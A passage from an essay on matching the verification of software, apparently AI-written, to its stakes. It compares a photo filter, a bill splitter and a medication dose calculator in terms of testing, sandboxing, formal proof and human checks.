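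| | Uses per year | Chance of noticing | Acceptable unnoticed errors | Highest error rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo filter | 1,000 | 90% | 10 a year | 10% | about 30 |
| Bill splitter | 500 | 50% | 1 a year | 0.4% | 750 |
| Dose calculator | 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 100 years | 0.0001% | 3 million |

#### The photo filter

The sandbox should let a photo filter read the original photos and write its results to new files, but not change the originals. The user can then delete a bad result and still have the original. Testing the filter on about 30 varied photos is enough.

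A proof of correctness would make little sense for the photo filter, because nobody can define an attractive photo precisely and many filters contain neural networks. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) makes a similar point about social media services, where right and wrong are much harder to define than in mathematics. Buterin is right that containment makes most correctness unnecessary for a program like the filter, as long as the policy protects the original photos.

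#### The bill splitter

A computer can run 750 random tests of the splitter in seconds. The tests should include refunds and start from existing debts. Since small errors are hard to notice, the friends should also run a result checker before each save and keep the list of bills so they can recompute the balances.

A proof of the splitting loop now takes little enough work to be worth having, but the friends could manage without it. They would gain more by sending each member a message with the bill and the shares. This takes almost no effort, and Ben is the person most likely to notice that Ana entered 1,205 cents for a bill of 1,250.

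#### The dose calculator

Three million tests are feasible for a short formula, but they count as evidence only if they resemble real use and something reliable determines the right answers. A proof is a better choice. The central formula is simple:

dose = weight × amount per kilogram.

The specification should also state the units, the rounding rule and the largest permitted dose. Kleppmann notes that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices. With current AI tools, the effort of proving a formula this short is no longer a good reason to skip the proof.

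The proof won't protect a patient from a wrong entry. Suppose a child weighs 20 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 300 milligrams in total. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds, the program treats 44 pounds as 44 kilograms and correctly computes 660 milligrams, more than twice the right dose. A general limit of 1,000 milligrams wouldn't catch this. Comparing the weight with the child's age probably would, and so might a pharmacist who separately works out the dose from the patient's record.

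If such checks raised the chance of noticing an error from 90% to 99%, the program's acceptable error rate would be ten times higher. The hospital should use them in addition to the proof, because they catch errors the proof doesn't cover. When a check fails, the calculator should withhold its answer, and the staff should work out the dose by hand.

The hospital also needs to check the table of each drug's dose per kilogram. Shaw uses the security company CrowdStrike to show why data need as much care as code. CrowdStrike had validated its latest code release months earlier, but in July 2024 it distributed a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company identified the flaw within hours, but people had to restart many of the computers by hand, so the disruption lasted for days. A wrong entry in the drug table could affect many patients before anyone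 noticed, so a pharmacist should approve every change.

#### When a program gets a new job

Shaw warns that people tend to give successful products new responsibilities, and that developers should then demand more confidence in those products. If the hospital connects the calculator directly to a pump and nobody checks the dose, the chance of noticing an error in time falls to about zero, and the highest acceptable error rate falls from one in a million to one in ten million. If the friends let the splitter send bank transfers, they may no longer be able to correct a mistake by changing a number in a file. Even the photo filter needs stricter checks if Ana uses it to make a faded receipt readable, because a change that improves the picture could turn a 3 into an 8.
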